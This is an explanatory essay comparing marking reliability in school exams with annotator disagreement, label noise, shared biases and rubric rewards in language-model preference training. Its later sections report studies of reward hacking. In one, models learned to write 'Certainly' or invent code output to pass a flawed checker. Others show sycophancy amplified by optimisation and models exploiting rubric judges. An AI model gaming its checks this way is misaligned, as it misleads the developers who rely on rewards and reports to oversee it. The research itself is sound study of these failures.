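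To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues collected pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had preferred opposite responses. They left out pairs where nobody felt strongly, which left 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these and sorted them into ten causes, allowing more than one per pair. The most common cause was disagreement over how long and detailed a response should be, which played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Vague prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. In one, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%.

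In Black and Newton's terms, vague prompts cause inferential uncertainty, and differences of taste about length or format cause definitional uncertainty. Judging preferences is therefore more like marking English language than marking biology. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But their method was unlikely to reveal mistakes, because all ten causes in their list are features of the prompt or the responses, and none covers an annotator who clicked without reading. If one response is longer than the other, length will look like a plausible reason for any disagreement. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the causes. When three of them independently coded new examples, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a strict measure that required identical sets of causes.

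### Annotators who disagree with themselves

One way to detect carelessness, or the lack of any real opinion, is to ask the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, looked for repeated questions in existing data. They distinguish four types of response:

- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled.
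- A constructed preference is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording or the occasion.
- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to enter something.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task or an unread response.

Survey researchers are familiar with non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same question months apart, their answers on several political issues were close to random. Examiners have this problem less, because the mark scheme gives them a reason to choose one mark over another even if they have no opinion of their own.

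The study used two datasets with scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired similar prompts that the same annotator had judged. Similarity had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, on a measure where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was the case for 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

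Neither figure measures inconsistency cleanly, because many of the paired items differed. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator gave different scores to different answers, as annotators should. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check at the same threshold covered 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% of them inconsistent.

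The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. The researchers expected the second to get a higher harm score. Across the four pairs, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 106 times. All 106 are among the 240 "inconsistencies", although the annotators ranked the prompts in the order the researchers expected.

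The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a fairer test. Annotators scored the two items in a pair more than 15 points apart 29% of the time. The rate was 11% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 42% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave the reactor requests 100 and 0. But one reactor request averaged 15 points higher than the other, so annotators may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers didn't.

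The most convincing evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses from the same model to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference, based largely on the content of the exchange. If they couldn't think of a plausible preference someone might have about it, they leaned towards calling the case a non-attitude, and they put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, in that category. An annotator who moved the slider without looking would have produced the same scores.

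Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these annotators, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, rather than using the pairs of similar prompts. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random selection of prompts that the same person had scored. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high one as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

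An annotator can also get a high ratio by making careful distinctions. Suppose someone considers fiction about cruelty to animals harmless but instructions for it dangerous, and scores five prompts on the subject 5, 5, 5, 95 and 95. The filter could remove this annotator, even though they might give exactly the same scores next month. It would keep a colleague who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions the subject.

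The filter also changes the balance of opinion. Annotators with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others, so keeping only them removes the more permissive half of the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, but the filter may equally be removing a consistent minority with more permissive views. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted their ratios, so there is no sign that the filter disproportionately removes a particular social group. However, in the researchers' statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio and the annotator for only about 11%, so the ratio is a poor way to identify unreliable people.

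In a simulation with panels of five annotators, verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when the panels came only from annotators with low ratios, but also on 11 when they came only from those with high ratios. Dropping half the annotators at random would presumably flip some borderline verdicts too, so only the flips beyond that number would be due to the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Their simplest recommendation is easier to defend. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, well spaced, and checking whether the verdicts stay the same.

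### Features that sway markers without being quality

Agreement rates and retests don't reveal a bias that all markers share, so researchers look for one by changing a single feature of the work while keeping the content the same.

Handwriting is a classic source of marking bias. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, list studies from the 1920s onwards in which teachers gave higher marks to essays in good handwriting. In a 1976 experiment by Markham, 45 teachers and 36 student teachers consistently scored neater papers higher, regardless of content. Experienced examiners seem to resist this bias. Massey found in 1983 that untidiness had no relation to the marks A level English literature examiners gave, and Baird found no handwriting bias in A level English literature or chemistry in 1998. Having everyone type would remove differences in handwriting,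 but several studies in the review found that markers judge typed scripts more harshly than handwritten ones.

The closest equivalent in preference data is formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one response used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The structured responses may also have had better content, so this doesn't prove a bias. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature and keep everything else the same, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models strongly favoured the structured versions, and their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, so people seem to have liked the lists even then. For jargon, the models' choices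 differed from the majority's on more than half of pairs.

Length is harder to interpret because longer answers often contain more. Massey's examiners gave higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more quotations, which is appropriate if the extra material deserved credit. In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), Nagl reviews the research and notes that marks for law exams also rise with length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judge models did so in 64.9%. The 60.2% reflects both bias and real differences in quality. The gap between people and models is more informative because both judged the same pairs. For overall quality, there was practically no gap when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but it reached 9.1 percentage points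 when one response was at least twice as long.

The rewritten pairs suggest that people don't reward padding for its own sake. Averaged over five features, including length and structure, the correlation between exaggerating a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and positive for a reward model (+0.36). This average is weak evidence about length alone, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found only a modest effect of length in ordinary preference data, where the responses people chose were slightly longer than those they rejected.

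The chosen responses in that data were also slightly more positive in tone. There is less evidence about confident tone. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote between chatbots, lists confidence, length and emojis as features that may win votes, but doesn't measure their effect. The evidence on flattery conflicts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering version only about half the time. Their annotators read flattery of somebody else's opinion, and people may find it more persuasive when the opinion is their own.

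The order in which markers see work also affects the marks they give. In a 1975 experiment by Hales and Tokar, student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Spear later found the same effect in science reports after only two pieces of contrasting work. In a series of experiments, Hughes and colleagues tried warning markers about the effect, having them sort the essays by quality first and giving them model essays, but none of these measures worked. English examiners in Ofqual's study compared each answer with the previous one, although exam boards usually tell them not to.

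In preference data, the main order problem is which response comes first. *PRIMEAPE* tested judge models with both orders of each pair. The models chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict when the order changed in only 64.8%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position effects of 2% to 28% in every reward model tested. Both results come from models, so they don't show how strongly position sways people.

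Shuffling the order of responses stops a position bias from favouring one system over another, but it doesn't correct the individual labels. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will produce random labels instead of skewed ones. Random order would have a similar effect in exams. When Meadows and Billington wrote their review, the exam board AQA told examiners to mark one school at a time, so an average script from a strong school was more likely to be marked just after a good one. If examiners saw scripts in random order, some candidates would still lose marks because the previous script was better, but their school would no longer affect how likely that was.

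## What wrong marks do to grades and wrong labels do to rewards

A marking error changes a candidate's grade only if it moves the total mark across a grade boundary. Ofqual therefore converts marking differences into the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, which is the grade they would get if every answer were given its definitive mark.

### From marking errors to grades

For each question, Rhead and colleagues subtract the definitive mark from the examiner's mark on each seed, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of the differences. (They assume that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly.) To get figures for the whole exam paper, they add up the means and the variances of its questions. They add variances rather than standard deviations because the errors on different questions are roughly independent. If a paper has 16 questions and each has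 a standard deviation of one mark, the total has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 marks.

The next step is to compare that spread with the distance to the grade boundaries. Suppose one grade starts at 50 marks and the next at 60, and examiners are neither harsh nor lenient on average. A script with a definitive total of 55 keeps its grade if the error is less than five marks in either direction, or 1.25 standard deviations. On a normal curve, that happens 79% of the time. A script with a definitive total of 51 is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the lower boundary, though it is 2.25 below the upper one:

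$$P(\text{same grade}) = \Phi(2.25) - \Phi(-0.25) \approx 0.988 - 0.401 \approx 0.59$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

Finally, Rhead and colleagues average these probabilities over all possible totals, weighted by how many candidates got each one. If the candidates are spread evenly between 50 and 60, the average is 0.68. Halving the standard deviation to 2 marks would raise it to 0.84, but so would setting the boundaries 20 marks apart. The average therefore depends on the design of the exam paper as well as on the marking. An exam paper that spreads candidates over more of the mark range has wider grades, so the same marking errors change fewer candidates' grades.

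For whole qualifications in 2017, the probability ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. Single papers averaged less, about 0.88 and 0.45 in the same subjects. Combining papers helps because the grade widths add in full while the errors partly cancel. When three papers like the one in the example are combined, the grades are 30 marks wide, but the standard deviation grows only from 4 to 6.9, and the average probability rises from 0.68 to 0.82. A candidate one mark above a boundary is no more likely than before to get the right grade (the probability is about 0.56), but a smaller share of candidates is that close.

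Large errors in grades are rare. In every qualification, more than 95% of candidates could expect to receive the definitive grade or one next to it. The top and bottom grades are easier to get right because errors can only go in one direction, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

When Ofqual published these figures in 2018, headlines suggested that up to 40% of grades were "wrong". The education magazine Tes reported the dispute in *Need to know* (2018). The Headmasters' and Headmistresses' Conference, which represents independent schools, called the unreliability in humanities subjects "extreme". Ofqual replied that the definitive mark is a research tool and not always the only right mark.

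Ofqual is right that the figures don't separate mistakes from legitimate differences, so they can't show that 48% of English language and literature grades were wrong. But whether a candidate gets the grade they need for a college place still depends on which examiners mark their answers. The comparison with definitive marks understates this dependence. In the single-paper example, 68% of scripts get the definitive grade, but two sets of examiners marking every script independently would give the same grade to only about 57%.

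Some errors don't cancel. On one older paper that Rhead and colleagues examined, candidates could choose between two questions. Examiners marked the first an average of 2.5 marks below the definitive mark and the second 1.2 marks above it, so equally good answers to the two questions would typically end up 3.7 marks apart. The board sets grade boundaries after marking, so it could have lowered them if examiners had been equally harsh on both questions, but moving the boundaries can't correct a bias that affects only some candidates.

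### Random errors in preference labels

A reward model has no grade boundaries, but it does have to learn which of two responses is better. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer response A if they all paid attention, and that each label then flips at random with probability $e$, because of misclicks and lapses. A label favours A if a preference for A survives or a preference for B flips, so the share of labels that favour A is

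$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

We estimated earlier, from 73% agreement, that about 16% of labels are wrong. At that rate, a true preference of 90% for A appears as 77% in the labels. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 90% into a reward gap of 2.2 and 77% into a gap of 1.2, so the reward model still scores A higher but underestimates how much better it is.

| Labels flipped | Labels that favour A | Reward gap | Labels needed to order a close pair |
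|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 16% | 77% | 1.22 | 2.2× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the majority's lead by $1-2e$. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to order a close pair with the same confidence. When $e$ is 16%, that is roughly twice as many.

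Random label flips also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With 16% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 84% of comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.66. The reward model may then score a dangerous answer only slightly lower than a mediocre one.

A developer who knows $e$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The corrected penalty for each pair is $1-e$ times the penalty for the recorded label, minus $e$ times the penalty for the opposite label, all divided by $1-2e$. This correction breaks down as $e$ approaches 50%, because the divisor approaches zero, but the book gives 5% to 20% as the range for most real annotation noise. A harder problem is that the correction assumes the same error rate for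 every pair, whereas annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026).

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.5 on the reward scale, so that unbiased annotators would choose it 62% of the time. If annotators also add 0.8 to the longer answer's score for its length, the shorter one scores 0.3 lower and is chosen only 43% of the time. With 100 labels, there is about a 6% chance that a majority favours the shorter answer. With 10,000 labels that chance is practically zero, so the extra labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

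The same formula covers both cases. Random errors preserve the order of a pair as long as they flip fewer than half of its labels. A shared bias is dangerous because it can make most labels wrong on the pairs it affects, even if the error rate over the whole dataset is modest.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the true reward in two sets of recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one set and 55% in the other. Careless clicking alone wouldn't push the rate above about 50%, so the annotators were probably judging something other than what the simulator rewards.

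Shared working conditions might also bias labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain may all start to favour the same kind of response, such as an emotionally intense one. If each annotator's mood varied independently around a stable preference, the effects would average out, but averaging would not remove a shift in one direction. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but has no evidence yet that such a shift occurs.

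In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a shared preference for agreement gets into the reward. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. Only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user matter, because the reward model learns how to rank the two kinds from these alone. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, responses that agree get a higher average reward than those that correct exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive.

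That condition is different from winning most comparisons. Suppose annotators narrowly prefer the agreeing response, by 55% to 45%, on nine pairs out of ten. On the tenth, the belief is dangerous, so only 2% choose the agreeing response. The log-odds are +0.2 on the nine pairs and −3.9 on the tenth, which average to about −0.2. The reward model would score correction higher on average, although agreement wins 90% of the pairs. Near-unanimous correct verdicts on a few clear cases can therefore outweigh a mild bias on many others, if the training data includes those cases.

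### Experiments with noisy labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen 0% to 50% of the pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

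Those results fit the calculation above, where the reward gap halves at a flip rate between 19% and 25% for true preferences of up to 90%. They also show that developers can easily miss the damage, because test accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher, and random flips rarely change that.

A second dataset shows similarly gradual losses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757. About half of the random labels will be right by chance, so replacing half the labels is closer to flipping 25% of them than 50%. With only random labels, the score was 0.532, about what guessing would achieve.

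Wu also found that where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. When he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, the resulting reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 23% of test pairs. When he reversed the 30% with the smallest gaps, the models disagreed on about 40%, close to the 44% he got by reversing a random half of the dataset. Pairs with small gaps resemble scripts near a grade boundary, and annotators make most of their mistakes on them.

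Real annotators, however, get some close pairs right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested a more realistic kind of noise. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so labels on close pairs flipped more often, but never more than half the time on average. This changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved with more data, much as those trained on clean labels did. The contrast with Wu's experiment suggests that noise on close pairs becomes destructive only once most labels on a given kind of pair are wrong.

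Even random errors can have a systematic effect, though. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 in Wu's clean data and 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. The flips were unrelated to length, but they weakened the evidence about quality, and the reward model came to depend more on length, which is easy to detect.

Researchers often study how noise affects a trained model by using tasks with checkable answers, because they can then compare the reward with the truth. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such training, in which a program or judge model marks each answer right or wrong. In one study, a language model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. Without the reversals, the model reached 75.9%. Another model's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed,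 so developers can't rely on models to tolerate such errors.

DPO seems more sensitive to wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the accuracy of DPO-trained models dropped sharply as the share of flipped labels grew, and that methods designed for noisy labels performed better. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point to one likely reason in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Once a developer reduces five votes to one label, standard DPO trains the model to separate the two responses as strongly for a 3–2 split as for a 5–0 vote.

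### Why optimisation exploits errors

Reward models also make their own mistakes, because no finite set of labels covers every response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised responses to score well on the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation.

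The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed across responses, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will then score about 3.5 units above average, but half of that is error. Optimisation still helps, because the chosen response is about 1.8 units better than average.

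Quality falls when the highest scores go mostly to bad responses. Suppose 1% of responses contain a trick, such as confident nonsense, that the reward model scores above everything else. A response picked at random has a 1% chance of containing the trick, but the highest-scoring of 100 responses (best-of-100) contains it 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because each reward makes the trick more common in the next round. Exam candidates can rarely exploit examiners' mistakes this way because they have only one attempt.

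Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built different errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting bad answers did far more damage:

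| Error in the checker | What the model learned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct arithmetic | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with "Certainly", then do mostly correct arithmetic | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | 0.6% |

The accuracy figures are from Gupta and Joshi's review. The "python" rule was so harmful because the behaviour that triggered it replaced the arithmetic, whereas a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, so the starting error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. An unpredictable mistake is therefore safer than a consistent one, though an exam board would try to eliminate both.

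Rewards learned from preferences can be exploited in the same way. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 responses that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment shows that optimisation can magnify a reward model's preferences, good or bad, but it doesn't prove that annotators caused the bias towards endorsement.

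More labels allow more optimisation before this becomes a problem, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow no faster than $\log M$, because the labels can't support any further optimisation. Their experiments selected from existing responses instead of training a model, and the noise they added was random, so the result doesn't cover shared biases.

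Judge models have not solved the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. They used a larger model trained on Reddit votes as the reference. One judge that reasoned before each verdict agreed with the reference on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs, but the story-writing model trained with it peaked at a reference rating of 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed pairs, yet the models trained with them reached a better peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

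The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The reference is a model that matched the Reddit votes only 79% of the time, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the results show a weakness in testing judges on a fixed set of responses. An examiner's seeds come from the same exam as the rest of the scripts, but a language model's responses change during training, so a judge that was accurate on earlier responses may be wrong about later ones.

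Larger reward models are generally harder to over-optimise, according to research summarised in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), but more capable models are often better at exploiting a flawed reward. Developers can also collect new human labels on the model's latest responses and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less.

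## Mark schemes and rubrics

The mark scheme is an exam board's first chance to prevent disagreement between examiners, because it sets out what earns marks before live marking starts. A rubric guides judges of model outputs in the same way, but it also affects what the model learns to write. A vague criterion that might lose an exam candidate a mark can, in training, lead judges to reward the same useless sentence thousands of times.

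### Points-based and levels-based mark schemes

*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) sorts exam questions into three types. An objective question has only one acceptable answer, such as a number or a letter. For a points-based question, the mark scheme lists what earns credit, usually at one mark per point, and the examiner looks for those points in the candidate's own words. For a levels-based question, the mark scheme describes several standards of answer, each worth a band of marks, and the examiner picks the description that fits best.

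One of Bramley's examples is a two-mark question that asks candidates to name two types of rock. The mark scheme reads "Any two from: igneous, sedimentary, metamorphic". A candidate who writes "sedimentary and lava rock" gets one mark for "sedimentary", and the examiner has to decide whether "lava rock" is close enough to "igneous".

A levels-based mark scheme for an eight-mark question on whether a town should build a sea wall might look like this:

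| Level | Marks | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–8 | Weighs both sides using evidence and reaches a supported conclusion |
| 3 | 5–6 | Covers both sides with some evidence, but the conclusion is weak |
| 2 | 3–4 | Develops one side, or mentions both with little evidence |
| 1 | 1–2 | Makes simple statements about sea walls |

*The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes* notes that examiners typically choose a level first and then a mark within it. Suppose an answer weighs both sides with excellent evidence but never reaches a conclusion. One examiner might put it at the bottom of level 4, for 7 marks, and another at the bottom of level 3, for 5. Both have understood the answer, so their disagreement is a case of definitional uncertainty.

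### Features that go with agreement

To find out which features of a mark scheme go with agreement, Bramley used the checks that team leaders make during live marking. His data came from 38 exam papers sat in 2006, with about 100 candidates each, and contained more than 114,000 pairs of marks, one from an assistant examiner and one from the team leader who re-marked the answer. A coder recorded simple features of each item, such as the maximum mark, the space for the answer and the number of creditworthy points in the mark scheme. Bramley then compared these features with the rate of exact agreement on 1,012 items. (The team leaders were checking paper scripts and could probably see the first examiner's marks, so all the rates may be somewhat high.)

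Three features accounted for most of what his statistical model could explain about agreement on objective and points-based items. The first was the maximum mark, for the reasons given earlier. The second was the type of item. Examiners agreed more often on objective items than on points-based items with the same maximum, by about 3 percentage points for one-mark items and about 10 for items worth five to nine marks. The third was the number of acceptable points. When a mark scheme listed more acceptable points than marks, as with the three types of rock, agreement was about 4 percentage points lower on items worth one or two marks, and the gap was wider on items worth more.

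Extra notes such as "also accept" or "only if" were associated with slightly higher agreement on most points-based items but lower agreement on objective ones. Bramley suggests that examiners mark objective items by scanning for one answer and so can miss an unusual but acceptable one. Alternatively, boards may add notes mainly to questions that have already produced awkward answers.

Bramley also tested whether examiners treat each mark as a separate decision. Examiners agreed on 96.7% of one-mark points-based items. If six-mark items were six such decisions, they would be expected to agree on about 82% of them. They agreed on 85%. By the same arithmetic, two judges who agree on 96.7% of individual rubric criteria would give identical verdicts on all 20 criteria of a long rubric only about half the time. Splitting a judgment into small parts therefore doesn't eliminate disagreement, but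 each disagreement changes the total score less.

Levels-based marking did better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. For items worth five to nine marks, median agreement was the same as for points-based items, and for items worth ten or more it was higher. But the long levels-based items came mostly from a few subjects, so the subject may explain the difference.

In *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, Pinot de Moira (2013) examined nine features of levels-based mark schemes to find which make marking more reliable, using more than 27,000 items from 133 exam units. Reliability was related to the number of marks in each level and to how much question-specific detail the level descriptions contained, but neither effect was statistically significant. Most of the variation came from the peculiarities of individual answers. The sample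 included no English and very little history, two subjects where levels-based marking matters most. In *Levels-based mark schemes and marking bias* (2011), Pinot de Moira had recommended giving every level the same number of marks, so that the distribution of marks depends on the quality of the answers rather than the layout of the levels.

### Experiments with altered mark schemes

Child, Munro and Benton (2015), in *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*, ran an experiment at Cambridge Assessment to test the effect of rewriting a mark scheme, which can't be measured from live marking. They took two questions from a GCSE English language paper, worth 14 and 40 marks, and made a second version of the mark scheme with the same levels and descriptions but a new layout. It printed each question in full, put key terms in bold, fitted each question's level descriptions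 on one page and moved guidance next to them. The new version was 10 pages long instead of 16.

The researchers recruited 20 examiners and paired them by their past marking grades. One examiner in each pair received the original version and the other received the new one. All had a four-hour training meeting with the same principal examiner. Three withdrew, leaving eight with the original version and nine with the new one. Each remaining examiner marked the same 150 scripts.

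| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, 14-mark question | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Intraclass correlation, 40-mark question | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Intraclass correlation, total | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Average distance from the median total | 3.67 marks | 3.76 marks |
| Average distance from the principal examiner's total | 5.33 marks | 5.19 marks |
| Standard deviation of totals | 7.88 marks | 8.45 marks |

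The correlation for the total improved by just enough to be statistically significant, but examiners' marks were no closer together. The correlation rose because examiners with the new version used more of the mark range, which increased the differences between scripts. That would still help candidates if the differences are real. Child and colleagues estimate that the A and C grade boundaries would be 15 marks apart instead of 13, so an error of a given size would change fewer grades. The spread of marks also moved closer to the principal examiner's. But with eight examiners in one group and nine in the other, a few cautious markers could have produced the whole effect.

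Changing a mark scheme's content seems to matter more than changing its layout. Nagl describes a study of a German law exam in which graders' marks for a script had a spread of 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one. Different graders marked under the two conditions, but the gap is large. Jonsson and Svingby's review of research on rubrics, which Nagl also cites, found that rubrics raise agreement most when they are analytic (scoring each quality separately), specific to the task, and accompanied by example answers or training.

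AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review for Ofqual, found that clarity was the factor most consistently linked to reliable marking, and advised boards to resist very detailed schemes. In one national English test for 14-year-olds, markers received assessment objectives, illustrative content, performance criteria and example answers, but they relied mostly on the performance criteria and were still unsure about several important points. AlphaPlus considered the evidence on analytic and holistic schemes unclear, so it isn't settled that exams should use the analytic schemes Jonsson and Svingby preferred.

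### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward combines a judge model's verdicts on weighted criteria into one number. The weight is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k v_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-v_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the criterion applies to the response and 0 if it doesn't. A response earns the weight of every good feature it has and every bad feature it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

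Suppose a model explains the tides to a ten-year-old like this: "The Moon's gravity pulls the sea into a bulge. When the Earth's rotation carries your beach through the bulge, the tide rises." A four-criterion rubric might score it as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Moon's gravity as a cause | 5 | Applies | 5 |
| Explains why most coasts have two high tides a day | 3 | Doesn't apply | 0 |
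| Uses language a ten-year-old would understand | 4 | Disputed | 4 or 0 |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | Doesn't apply | 3 |

The total weight is 15. If the judge thinks a ten-year-old would understand "rotation" and "bulge", the reward is 12/15, or 0.80; if not, it is 8/15, or 0.53. This one disputed criterion changes the reward by 4/15, or 0.27, which is its share of the total weight.

That can decide whether training encourages or discourages the response. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If the other explanations of the tides average 0.67, the disputed verdict determines whether this one becomes more or less likely.

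Some developers instead subtract the weights of undesirable features and divide by the total of the positive weights alone. The response above would then score 9/12 or 5/12, but any two responses to the same prompt would still rank in the same order.

### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on such rewards for a long time. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three more capable models checked the judge's verdicts without influencing training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated their main measure, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

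| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
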